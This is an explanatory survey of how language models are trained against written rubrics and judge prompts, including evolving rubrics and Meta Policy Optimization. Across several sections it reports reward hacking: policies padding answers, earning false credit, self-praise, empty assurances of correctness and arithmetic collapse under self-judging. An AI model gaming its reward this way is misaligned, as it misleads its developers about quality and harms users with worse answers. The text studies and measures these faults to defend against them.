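# Evolving prompts and evaluation criteria during the training of language models

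## How language models are trained against written criteria, and how fixed criteria fail

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to make its answers useful, and much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A few lines of code can grade a sum or a computer program. No such check exists for an essay or a medical explanation, so developers often write down what a good answer contains and have a second language model grade answers against that description.

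The written criteria usually stay fixed throughout training while the model changes. Since 2025, a number of research groups have let the criteria change too. The case for doing so combines three claims: that better criteria produce a better model, that changing the criteria during training works better than keeping them fixed, and that changing them reduces reward hacking, in which the model raises its training score without improving the quality the score was meant to measure. An experiment can support any one of these claims without settling the other two.

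### The training loop

Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, reduces the many variants of this training to a language model that generates outputs, a reward model that evaluates them, and a learning strategy that turns the evaluations into updates. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy, or one complete sequence of actions if the policy uses tools.

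One common scorer is a preference reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a model R, which outputs a single number, to give the chosen answer the higher number. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual fitting loss as −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The resulting standard is stored in R's weights, where nobody can read it. Another kind of scorer, a judge, is a language model that scores rollouts by following written instructions that anyone can read, called its evaluation prompt. Editing a sentence of this prompt changes the scores at the next training step without any refitting.

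An evaluation prompt often contains a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the score of an answer y to a prompt x as

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c_j is 1 if the judge finds criterion j satisfied and 0 if not, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between long and short rubrics. Their weights were 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a named pitfall. Take a short rubric with two essential items, one important and one optional: an answer that misses only the important item scores 2.3/3.0, or about 0.77. Checking an answer against a known solution is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

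Their experiment shows the whole loop at modest scale. Strong OpenAI models, working from reference answers, wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many science prompts. The policy, an open model called Qwen2.5-7B, sampled 16 answers to each prompt. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, scored the answers, and an algorithm used the scores to update the policy's weights. In the best variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall grade instead of scoring each criterion separately. Compared with using a judge that had no rubric, this variant produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure deserves some caution because gpt-4o-mini also graded the final answers. GPQA-Diamond is a cleaner check because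 it supplied no reward during training. No rubric changed during a run, so the results bear on whether a better standard helps, but not on whether changing the standard during training does.

Keeping a rubric fixed during training saves money. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that developers pay for writing the rubric only once, perhaps with an expensive model, but pay for judging at every training step, where a batch of B prompts with G answers each takes B × G judge calls. A method that rewrites the rubric during training gives up part of that saving.

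### From scores to updates

A raw score does not show whether the algorithm should make a rollout more or less likely, because a score of 0.8 is good on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Algorithms therefore use an advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than expected.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets the expected level from a second trained network, the value model, which according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) is often as large as the policy itself. For each token, PPO takes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the updated policy and its probability before the update, and maximises

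$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where A is the advantage and ε a small constant. If A is positive, raising the token's probability stops paying once ρ reaches 1+ε. If A is negative, lowering it stops paying at 1−ε. The clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts moves the policy.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipping and drops the value model. The policy samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt (64 in that paper), the scorer assigns rewards r₁ to r_G, and the group's own average serves as the expected level:

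$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Every token of rollout i gets the advantage A_i. Training makes the rollout more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, use only the difference r_i − mean(r), because the division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly every rollout succeeds or nearly every one fails. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that without the division, prompts on which only a few of many attempts succeed count for less, and those may be the ones worth learning from. With or without the division, only differences within a group matter, so sixteen answers that all score 0.9 move the policy no more than sixteen that all score 0.1.

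### Four problems of a static specification

A static specification is a prompt, rubric or reward model that stays the same throughout a training run. The case against it is based on four separate problems that don't all need the same fix.

**Reward hacking.** No written criterion fully captures its purpose, and training favours whatever raises the score, including answers that fit only the wording. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes several forms. A policy rewarded for completeness produces long answers with little in them, and one rewarded for safety refuses harmless requests. Another repeats phrases from the rubric, such as a declaration that it has ensured safety, without doing the work they describe. The survey treats over-optimisation of an imperfect score as an established finding, and its account of how this happens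 with rubrics as a synthesis of the literature. Experiments with fixed judges have since measured the effect. A static specification is vulnerable because any loophole the policy finds stays open until the run ends.

**Saturation.** Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria and the policy samples four answers, A to D, that satisfy all of them. Every answer scores 1, which is also the average, so every advantage is 0. If the rubric gains a fourth criterion of the same weight that only A and B satisfy, C and D score 0.75 and the average falls to 0.875. A and B then have positive advantages, and C and D have negative ones.

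| Answer | Score, three criteria | Advantage | Score, four criteria | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.125 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.125 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.125 |

The answers are the same as before, but the update now pushes the policy toward A and B. These advantages are plain differences from the group's mean score. The original GRPO formula divides them by the standard deviation of the four scores, which is also 0.125, so the advantages become +1 and −1. They would be the same however little weight the fourth criterion carried, because each score's difference from the mean shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation. In a saturated group, the one criterion that still separates the answers therefore controls the entire update. This is useful if the criterion tracks quality, but a criterion that rewarded the use of a fashionable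 word would produce the same numbers. Scores should vary whenever the answers differ in quality, as *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) states.

When all the rewards in a group are identical, the original formula divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set the advantage to 0 (*SCOPE-RL*, 2026). *PAPO* (2026) found that with right-or-wrong rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% over training, while accuracy levelled off. Rubrics give finer scores and should keep answers distinguishable for longer, but these scores also cluster near the maximum. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), every answer scored at least 0.8 in roughly 75% of the policy's rollout groups. Small differences can remain in such groups and still provide some training signal.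 The method in that paper updates its rubrics during training, so updating them does not guarantee that scores will stay spread out.

New criteria can restore the signal. *ARBOR* (2026) trained search agents, which answer questions by issuing search queries, and added rubric scores to the reward for the final answer. Of the groups in which every attempt had earned the same reward, between 32% and 42% then had differing rewards. The effect was strongest in groups where every attempt had failed, unlike the example in the table, where all four answers were perfect.

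Other remedies leave the criteria unchanged. *DAPO* (2025) discards prompts on which all answers are right or all are wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tests, among other things, adding artificial zeros to a group's rewards before computing advantages. With four perfect answers and four added zeros, each answer gets an advantage of +1, so the policy learns from them again, although the equal advantages don't distinguish better answers from worse ones. Simple fixes like these are a fairer comparison for an evolving rubric than a stalled run.

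People write a rubric, or collect comparisons for a reward model, with certain answers in mind, and training then moves the policy toward answers they did not foresee. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this a failure of coverage and distinguish it from hacking, though the difference is not always easy to draw in practice. For example, if a rubric has no criterion about evidence, a policy can start to support its arguments with statistics, some of them unsupported, and the score may ignore them without rewarding them. A criterion can also become less useful even if its wording stays the same. Shan and Shao observe that "factual accuracy" means something different for a model that is mostly right than for one that is mostly wrong.

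A common precaution is to limit the damage from reward model errors by penalizing the policy for moving far from a reference copy of itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues explain that a learned reward model is accurate on answers like those it was fitted to, so the policy should stay near them. As early as 2024, *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model may not suffice to supervise the current policy, and instead tried retraining the reward model on fresh samples mixed with 10% of older data. Performance improved over two rounds, mostly in the first, but the policy had also trained for longer by the later rounds, so the result alone does not show how much retraining the reward model helped.

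A fixed set of criteria suits some tasks and skill levels but not others. Gunjal and colleagues tested a version of their method that used one generic list of criteria for every prompt, such as whether the answer is concise and contains correct information. It did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, and they attribute this to requirements and common errors that the generic list missed. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Evaluative Thinking* that the right level of detail also depends on the policy's skill. Very detailed criteria may be too complex to guide a policy that still writes poor answers, while coarse criteria rate all of a good policy's answers "good enough" and give it no way to improve. Finding the right level for each new task takes a lot of manual prompt engineering.

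Hacking, saturation and unforeseen behaviour grow worse as the policy changes, which is a reason to revise the criteria during training. Task variability is only partly such a reason. Rubrics written separately for each prompt before training account for differences between tasks, and they need revision only where they don't match the policy's current skill. If a study compares an evolving, detailed rubric with a fixed, generic one, any gain could come from either the evolution or the detail.

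### The text the judge reads and the text the policy reads

Two different texts can change during training, and published work describes both as prompts. Training looks for weights θ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\,o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s,q)}\big[R_C(q,o)\big]$$

that is, the average reward of rollouts o which the policy π produces when it receives a task q together with standing instructions s, its system prompt. C stands for the criteria in the evaluation prompt. Rewriting C changes the goal of training. Rewriting s leaves the goal where it was and changes how the policy pursues it.

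The effect of s alone can be large. Before any further training, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH500 benchmark with three prompt formats, keeping the weights, the problems and the standard of correctness the same. The model solved 69.0% of the problems when given only the question, 50.6% with a template that told it to reason step by step, and 0.0% with a template that described a conversation and required special tags around the reasoning. The researchers guess that the model had seen bare questions followed by answers during its earlier training.

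If "Give a source for every figure" is in the evaluation prompt, the policy loses reward whenever a source is missing. If the same sentence is in the system prompt, the policy can ignore it without losing reward, unless the criteria happen to cover it. After training, the rubric affects the model only through the weights it helped shape, whereas a system prompt can still be used in the finished product.

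Progress is harder to measure when the criteria change. In the worked example, the average score fell from 1 to 0.875 with no change in the answers, so a training curve spanning that edit would show a false decline in quality. Kim and colleagues similarly warn that their own curves rise partly because the rubrics gain criteria and wider scoring ranges. Methods that change the criteria therefore need external evaluation by a benchmark, judge or human that supplied no reward during training. When only the system prompt changes, scores before and after remain comparable, but any fault in the criteria also remains, and a more effective system prompt may help the policy exploit it sooner.

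### What "evolutionary" and "meta-optimisation" mean

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions. It scores them, selects the better ones and makes new candidates by mutation (changing one a little) and recombination (joining parts of two). When the candidates are prompts, a language model can mutate them by rewriting them. GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts and improves them while the model's weights stay fixed.

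Many methods described as evolving keep a single version rather than a population, so every later version builds on any bad revision they accept. EvoRS drafts several revisions of its scoring system, tests them on the same recorded rollouts and carries one forward, or none if no revision helps. This is mutation and selection, but EvoRS does not keep the rejected drafts as parents for later ones. Kim and colleagues generate several refinements of a rubric and merge them into one, which looks more like recombination without selection.

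Populations of rubrics are rare because properly testing a rubric means training a model against it and evaluating the result, so testing twenty rubrics takes twenty training runs. Methods therefore select rubrics by a measure that takes less compute, such as how a new rubric would have rescored old answers. A system prompt is much easier to test, because one only has to run the model with it and count the successes.

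Meta-optimisation means that one process adjusts the objective or instructions of another. In Meta Policy Optimization, the method of Kim and colleagues, the inner process trains the policy against the current rubric. In the outer process, a second language model, the meta-model, reads training data and rewrites the rubric after every fixed number of batches, but does not score the policy's answers. The method does not train the meta-model, which works from general instructions. *MetaEvo* (2026) applies the term to fine-tuning a model on pairs of better and worse guiding principles, so the model that writes the guidance has its own training objective. "Optimisation" describes *MetaEvo* more literally, because the meta-model in Meta Policy Optimization looks for weaknesses in a rubric and rewrites it without having to raise a separate score.

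In co-evolution, the policy and its criteria change in the same run, each in response to the other. This lets the criteria adapt as the policy changes, but a mistake in either also affects the other. Shan and Shao list feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the evaluator among the risks.

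## Experiments on how models exploit a fixed judge or rubric

A rising training score can mean that the answers are improving, or that the policy has learned to produce something the judge overrates. To tell which, researchers can keep the judge and rubric fixed, save copies of the policy during training (checkpoints), and have better judges score each copy's answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) did this for medicine and science and found two faults. Sometimes the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. In other cases the judge applies the criteria correctly, but the worse answer still scores higher under the rubric.

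### Re-scoring with a panel of stronger judges

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubrics from RubricHub, a large machine-written collection. In each field they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which supplied no reward during training, then scored the checkpoints on the same rubrics with the same grading instructions.

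Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with it on 92.1% in both fields. The weak judge's mistakes were mostly passing criteria it should have failed. In science, it wrongly passed 19.8% of criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%.

The panel's score for the policy trained with the weak medical judge rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, although its training score kept rising until near the end. The policy's score on HealthBench, the physician-written benchmark, also rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 on HealthBench and stayed near that score.

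Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail decisions per field, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79 and 82. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong training judge therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so when the two disagree, the training judge is not always wrong.

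Stronger evidence comes from how the two judges' scores diverge during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the first study, trained Qwen3-8B against GPT-4o-mini and re-scored it with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the hard part of HealthBench, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. If the training judge were merely lenient, its scores would be higher by a constant amount, but this would not make the stronger judge's scores fall. The argument fails if the stronger judge's errors change as the policy changes, and this does happen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to fool the reference judge as well.

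### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues call a criterion exploited if the training judge credits it and all three panel members reject it. They measured the exploited share of the criteria for which the policy had gained credit since the previous checkpoint. Under the weak medical judge, this share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so late in the run most of the policy's new credit was false. The share rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the effect is not limited to small models.

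The judge gave false credit in a few recurring ways. One criterion required at least three distinct items, each with an explanation, but the judge gave full credit for several relevant examples without checking either requirement. In other cases it accepted a recommendation without the required reason, inferred a claim the answer didn't make, or mistook a related concept for the right one. If a judge consistently overlooks missing explanations, an answer that only names things scores as high as one that explains them, so training doesn't reward the explanation.

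*MetaRubric* (2026) deleted content from answers and found that an answer could keep credit for a passage that had been removed. In recorded groups of rollouts, taking away credit for absent content could reverse the sign of an advantage, so a single misread criterion can make the algorithm reinforce an answer that it should have discouraged.

Real judges have many faults at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced a known fault in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as an answer that praises itself. Across two datasets and four features, the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On HealthBench, training without any bonus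 raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4 out of 100, whereas training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The rubrics were the same with and without the bonus, so judge error alone can make a policy worse even when the rubric otherwise works.

### A measure that needs no judge

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which they compute from the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric C into the policy's system prompt and let it write an answer y to the question x with the criteria in view. Then they compare how probable the policy finds that same answer with the rubric and without it. Apart from averaging, and with the sign chosen so that smaller is better, the gap is

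$$\log \pi(y\mid x,C)-\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

A large gap means the policy writes such answers only when it is given the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns during training to write them without it.

Under the weak medical judge, the gap shrank, stalled and then began to widen at step 250, the same step at which the panel's score peaked. The two turning points also coincided for the 14-billion-parameter policy, but were 75 steps apart for the largest policy. Stopping where the gap was smallest left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping where the training judge's score was highest. Using the gap to decide when to stop therefore works, but it improves the panel's score only slightly in these runs.

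In the controls for this measure, the panel gave even the untrained model 0.75 on medical questions when it was shown the rubric. Without the rubric, no checkpoint of the policy trained under the weak judge exceeded 0.38. The untrained model could already meet most of the rubric's criteria, and mainly lacked information about what they were.

The gap cannot be used to detect faults in the rubric, because the comparison answers are also written to the rubric. In the strong-judge runs, judges who did not see the rubric disagreed that there was steady progress, even though the gap kept shrinking.

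### Correct verdicts that favour a worse answer

For the strong-judge medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final policy's answers with those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On 432 prompts both methods produced a winner, and on 304 of these the rubric favoured the trained policy while the judges without a rubric favoured the untrained one. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost ground:

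| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This is probably because criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. One typical criterion rewards stating that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. An answer can earn this credit and lose almost none of its score for adding padding and false claims. During training, the satisfaction rate for presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate for the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

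Longer answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed as answers satisfied more of the presence criteria. This matters for reading the table because the judges were instructed to count false claims when rating factual correctness, and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. They were also instructed to rate conciseness separately. Judging "without a rubric" here therefore means using a different, more general standard that is harder on long answers. Doctors or patients might well share that preference, but none compared these answers in the study. Each configuration was also run only once.

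Training with a stronger judge reduced the loss of quality but didn't eliminate it. According to a single judge's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

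Besides missing penalties, the way scores are combined can make a correctly judged rubric go wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer that misses the one decisive step make up the points with unrequested advice. In one emergency, the trained policy's answer did not mention calling 911 until after 2,165 characters. Training raised coverage of the rubric, but the policy then scored below the untrained model on physicians' criteria that were not used in training. Grouping the rubric's criteria so that answers had to satisfy them together, with their wording unchanged, recovered a third of this loss.

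### Collapse under a single fixed question

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a much shorter standard. A judge reads a solution and answers a general question about it, such as "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that it gives to "yes". With several judges j and several questions k, the reward is

$$r=\sum_{j,k} v_j\,w_k\,\log p_{jk}$$

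Here v and w are fixed weights for the judges and the questions, and p is the probability that a judge gives to the desired reply.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose known answers allow external evaluation. In the main experiment, the judge was the policy with its current weights, so the question put to the judge stayed fixed while the model answering it changed. Accuracy rose from roughly 30% to above 90%, close to a run that used the true answers as its reward.

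When training continued far past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, or repeated the final answer over and over. In one problem, a customer's order comes to $15 and free delivery starts at $18, so he must spend another $3. The policy's solution gave the answer 12 at the start, put the order's total at $18, and ended with 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

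Accuracy also peaked and began to fall even when the judge was frozen, with either SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 in that role. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the policy's own verdict with those of three frozen models. This made the reward smoother, but the policy found patterns that most of the judges accepted, and accuracy collapsed as before. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes the same divergence in other training without labels, where in the extreme case the model gives the same answer to every problem.

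### Anchoring the judge with a few true answers

A small amount of outside information did prevent the collapse. For 10% of the training prompts, Rentschler and Roberts wrote the correct answer into the evaluation prompt, above the same question. The policy's input did not show which prompts these were. Accuracy then stayed stable through the extended training, but it declined slightly when they supplied answers for only 1% of prompts.

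It is surprising that known answers for 1% of prompts are nearly enough, since the tricks still raise the reward on the other 99%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also contribute. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest solution gets a "yes" probability of 0.9 and an empty assurance gets 0.99. The trick gains about 0.1 in log-probability. On a prompt with a known answer, the judge can detect that the answer is wrong, and if it gives "yes" a probability of 0.001, the trick loses about 6.9 compared with a correct solution. At these values, anchoring 1.4% of prompts removes the average gain from cheating. If the reward were the probability itself, it would take about 8%. Rubric scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so the very low figure may not apply to them.

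Other work supports using a few true labels but shows that their placement matters. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that true labels on well-chosen prompts reduced collapse in policies otherwise trained on their own majority answers, though in its collapse analysis the researchers already knew which majority answers were wrong. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge had rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the resulting model refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss. A few true labels spread across a dataset could easily miss a category like this.

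*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) corrects the judge directly by fitting two parameters on a small labelled set so that the judge's probabilities match how often it is right.

Anchoring a fixed judge with a few true answers stopped a collapse without changing the question, which makes it a serious alternative to changing the standard during training. A study that credits an evolving rubric with preventing reward hacking should include anchoring as a comparison, at least where true answers exist. They usually don't for essays or open-ended advice. Expert grades on a small sample might take their place, but Rentschler and Roberts tested anchoring only on arithmetic with a single correct number.

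### Which faults a new criterion can repair

If a rubric has no penalty for false statements, even a judge that applies it perfectly will let them pass. Adding a penalty fixes this if the judge can recognise false statements. But if the judge misreads criteria, adding one may not help, because the judge may misread that too.

A rubric for a medical question might have two equally weighted criteria. The first requires the answer to name three warning signs and explain each, and the second requires it to advise seeing a doctor. Answer A lists three signs without explaining any, while answer B explains two well and omits the third. Both advise seeing a doctor, so each meets only the second criterion, and a careful judge would score them equally. A judge that mistakes a mention for an explanation would credit A with both criteria. If a third criterion requires the answer to explain why fever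 with a stiff neck is an emergency, B does so, while A only lists the symptom.

| Criteria and judge | Score of A | Score of B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two criteria, judge misreads the first | 1 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Third criterion added, judge reads it correctly | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Third criterion added, judge misreads it too | 1 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| All three criteria, judge reads all correctly | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.17 |

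If the judge applies the new criterion correctly, it offsets the false credit but does not remove it, so the two answers tie although B is better. If the judge repeats its usual mistake, training still favours A. B scores higher only if the judge applies the first criterion correctly.

Changing the rubric during training can reduce exploitation somewhat, even if neither its wording nor the judge improves. Yang and colleagues dropped a random part of each rubric at every training step, without adding new criteria, and scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. With about half the criteria dropped, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and the stronger judge rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. The stronger judge's scores late in training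 rose by 2 and 7 points, respectively. Most of the false credit remained, and each condition was run only once.

The way the rubric changes also matters. In the same study, a method called POW3R gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group, an obvious remedy for saturation as well. It ended with 42.2% false credit, more than the unchanged rubric, and a lower score from the stronger judge. Yang and colleagues suspect that answers often differ most on the criteria the policy is starting to game.

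Rewording a rubric to say what evidence to look for can sometimes correct a judge's errors. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested a rubric rewritten this way on 52 failed task attempts by AI agents. An existing judging method had passed nine of these failures, and the judge with the new rubric passed six. No policy trained against the new rubric, so it is unknown whether the improvement would hold up against a model learning to get around it.

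## Rewriting the judge's prompt during training (Meta Policy Optimization)

Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), which Kim and colleagues published in April 2025, uses a second language model, the meta-model, to rewrite the judge's rubric while the policy trains against it. The weights of the judge and the meta-model stay fixed. In the prompts, the policy is a "student", the judge a "junior instructor" who grades the student's work, and the meta-model a "senior instructor" who corrects the grading.

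### The three steps of a rewrite

The meta-model rewrites the rubric after every k training batches, using n answers picked at random from the batches since the last rewrite. For each answer, it receives the task description, the instruction the policy was following, the current rubric, the judge's score and, if the dataset has one, a reference solution.

In the first step, analysis, the meta-model critiques the judge's score for one answer. Its instructions are to check whether the score is inflated, whether the answer strays from the task, whether the rubric overlooks anything important and whether the points add up. They also call for strict penalties for severe errors. They include no check for good answers that the judge underrated, so the rewrites probably lean toward stricter grading.

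In the refinement step, the meta-model turns each critique into a complete new rubric. It sets the headings, assigns points to each level of quality and gives an example of each level. It can also raise the maximum score so that the judge can distinguish between answers more finely.

The n answers produce n different rubrics, so a merging step combines them into one within a word limit. The judge uses the merged rubric from then on. Each rewrite takes 2n + 1 calls to the meta-model. In the main experiment, the judge scored 640 essays between rewrites, so the rewrites add little computation unless n is large.

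No step checks the new rubric before the judge starts using it. The meta-model does not compare it with human grades or test whether it ranks the sampled answers better than the old rubric did. A poor rewrite therefore stays in use until a later rewrite corrects it.

### One rubric over forty rewrites

The initial prompt for grading essays was a few lines long. It told the judge to act as an English instructor, focus on the "discourse" aspect of an essay or story, and give a whole-number score from 0 to 5.

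Kim and colleagues print the first and fortieth rewrites from a run in which the judge and the meta-model each had 32 billion parameters. The first rewrite already had six headings: task alignment and argument clarity, evidence and reasoning, counterarguments and refutation, structure and coherence, depth of analysis, and language and mechanics. Each heading had six levels, worth 0 to 5 points, and each level had a description and an example. Many of the examples came from essays the meta-model had just read, such as one on whether the United States is responsible for social backwardness in Iran. The judge then applied this rubric to essays on every other subject.

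The fortieth rewrite has the same six headings in the same order. Each is now worth 10 points, still with six levels (10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0). The descriptions are longer. Many of the examples are generic, and those that name a topic now concern higher education. This is consistent with the researchers' own inspection, in which they found that most meaningful changes came in the first 5 to 10 rewrites and that later ones were minor.

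The fortieth rewrite of the judge's prompt still had a fault from the first. On its 10-point scale for counterarguments, an essay that ignores them gets 2 points. An essay that raises some but refutes them weakly fits two descriptions, one worth 6 points and one worth 0. If the judge gives it the 0, the policy scores higher by leaving counterarguments out. The first rewrite has the same contradiction, with each score halved.

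The meta-model did catch a cruder fault. The policy was asked for an essay arguing that the US Drug Enforcement Agency does more harm than good, and it replied, "I'm ready when you are. Please provide the essay instruction." The judge gave this 3 out of 5. According to the meta-model's analysis, the policy had written no essay and the reply deserved 0. The proposed refinement extended the scale to 10 points and made length a criterion, so that an essay far below the required word count would fall to the lowest level.

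The repair was imperfect, because the task set a maximum of 350 words and no minimum. The fortieth rewrite in the printed run has nearly the same wording for that heading but does not mention length. Either the merging step dropped the clause or the example comes from a different run. At some points in training, MPO policies also produced answers in Chinese, bare titles and very short texts. Kim and colleagues report that the rewrites dealt with these cases, but don't say how often they occurred before and after the rewrites.

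They add that continued training under a fixed rubric would have reinforced such answers. The most direct control for this claim is their own training with the initial prompt held fixed, since a score out of 5 suggests that this prompt was still in use when the exploit appeared. Neither of the two policies trained that way collapsed, and both beat the untrained model by a wide margin.

### Why finer distinctions should give a sharper reward

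The formal case for MPO treats a rubric as a way of sorting texts into classes. Let r(s) be the true quality of a text s, which nobody can observe directly. All texts that a rubric cannot tell apart belong to one class and get the same reward. If O is the class of texts that receive the label o at phase t of training, Kim and colleagues take the reward to be the class's average quality:

$$R_t(o)=\frac{1}{|O_{o,t}|}\sum_{s\in O_{o,t}} r(s)$$

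The paper assumes that every class at phase t lies inside a single class of the previous phase, so rewriting the rubric can split classes but never join or reshuffle them. As the classes shrink, each class's average moves closer to the quality of each text in it.

Take three essays with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If the rubric puts them all in one class, each gets 0.6, and the policy learns nothing from comparing them. If a finer rubric separates the best one, it gets 0.9 and the other two get their average, 0.45. The numbers in brackets are each score's difference from the mean of the three, the simple form of the advantage:

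| True quality | One class | Best essay separated | Worst essay separated and scored as best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 (0) | 0.90 (+0.30) | 0.45 (−0.15) |
| 0.6 | 0.60 (0) | 0.45 (−0.15) | 0.45 (−0.15) |
| 0.3 | 0.60 (0) | 0.45 (−0.15) | 0.90 (+0.30) |
| Mean squared error | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.195 |

Separating the best essay cuts the mean squared error of the scores to a quarter. In general, splitting a class can never increase the squared error, as long as each new class gets its true average.

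The argument depends mostly on that condition. With true averages, even a pointless distinction is harmless. Suppose the new rubric separates essays that quote statistics from those that don't, and only the worst essay quotes any, all of them invented. A scorer using the true averages would give that essay 0.3 and the other two 0.75, which is still better than giving all three 0.6. A real judge doesn't have the true averages, and gives the higher score to whichever class the rubric describes as better. As the last column shows, training then favours the worst essay, and the error is more than three times what it was with no distinction.

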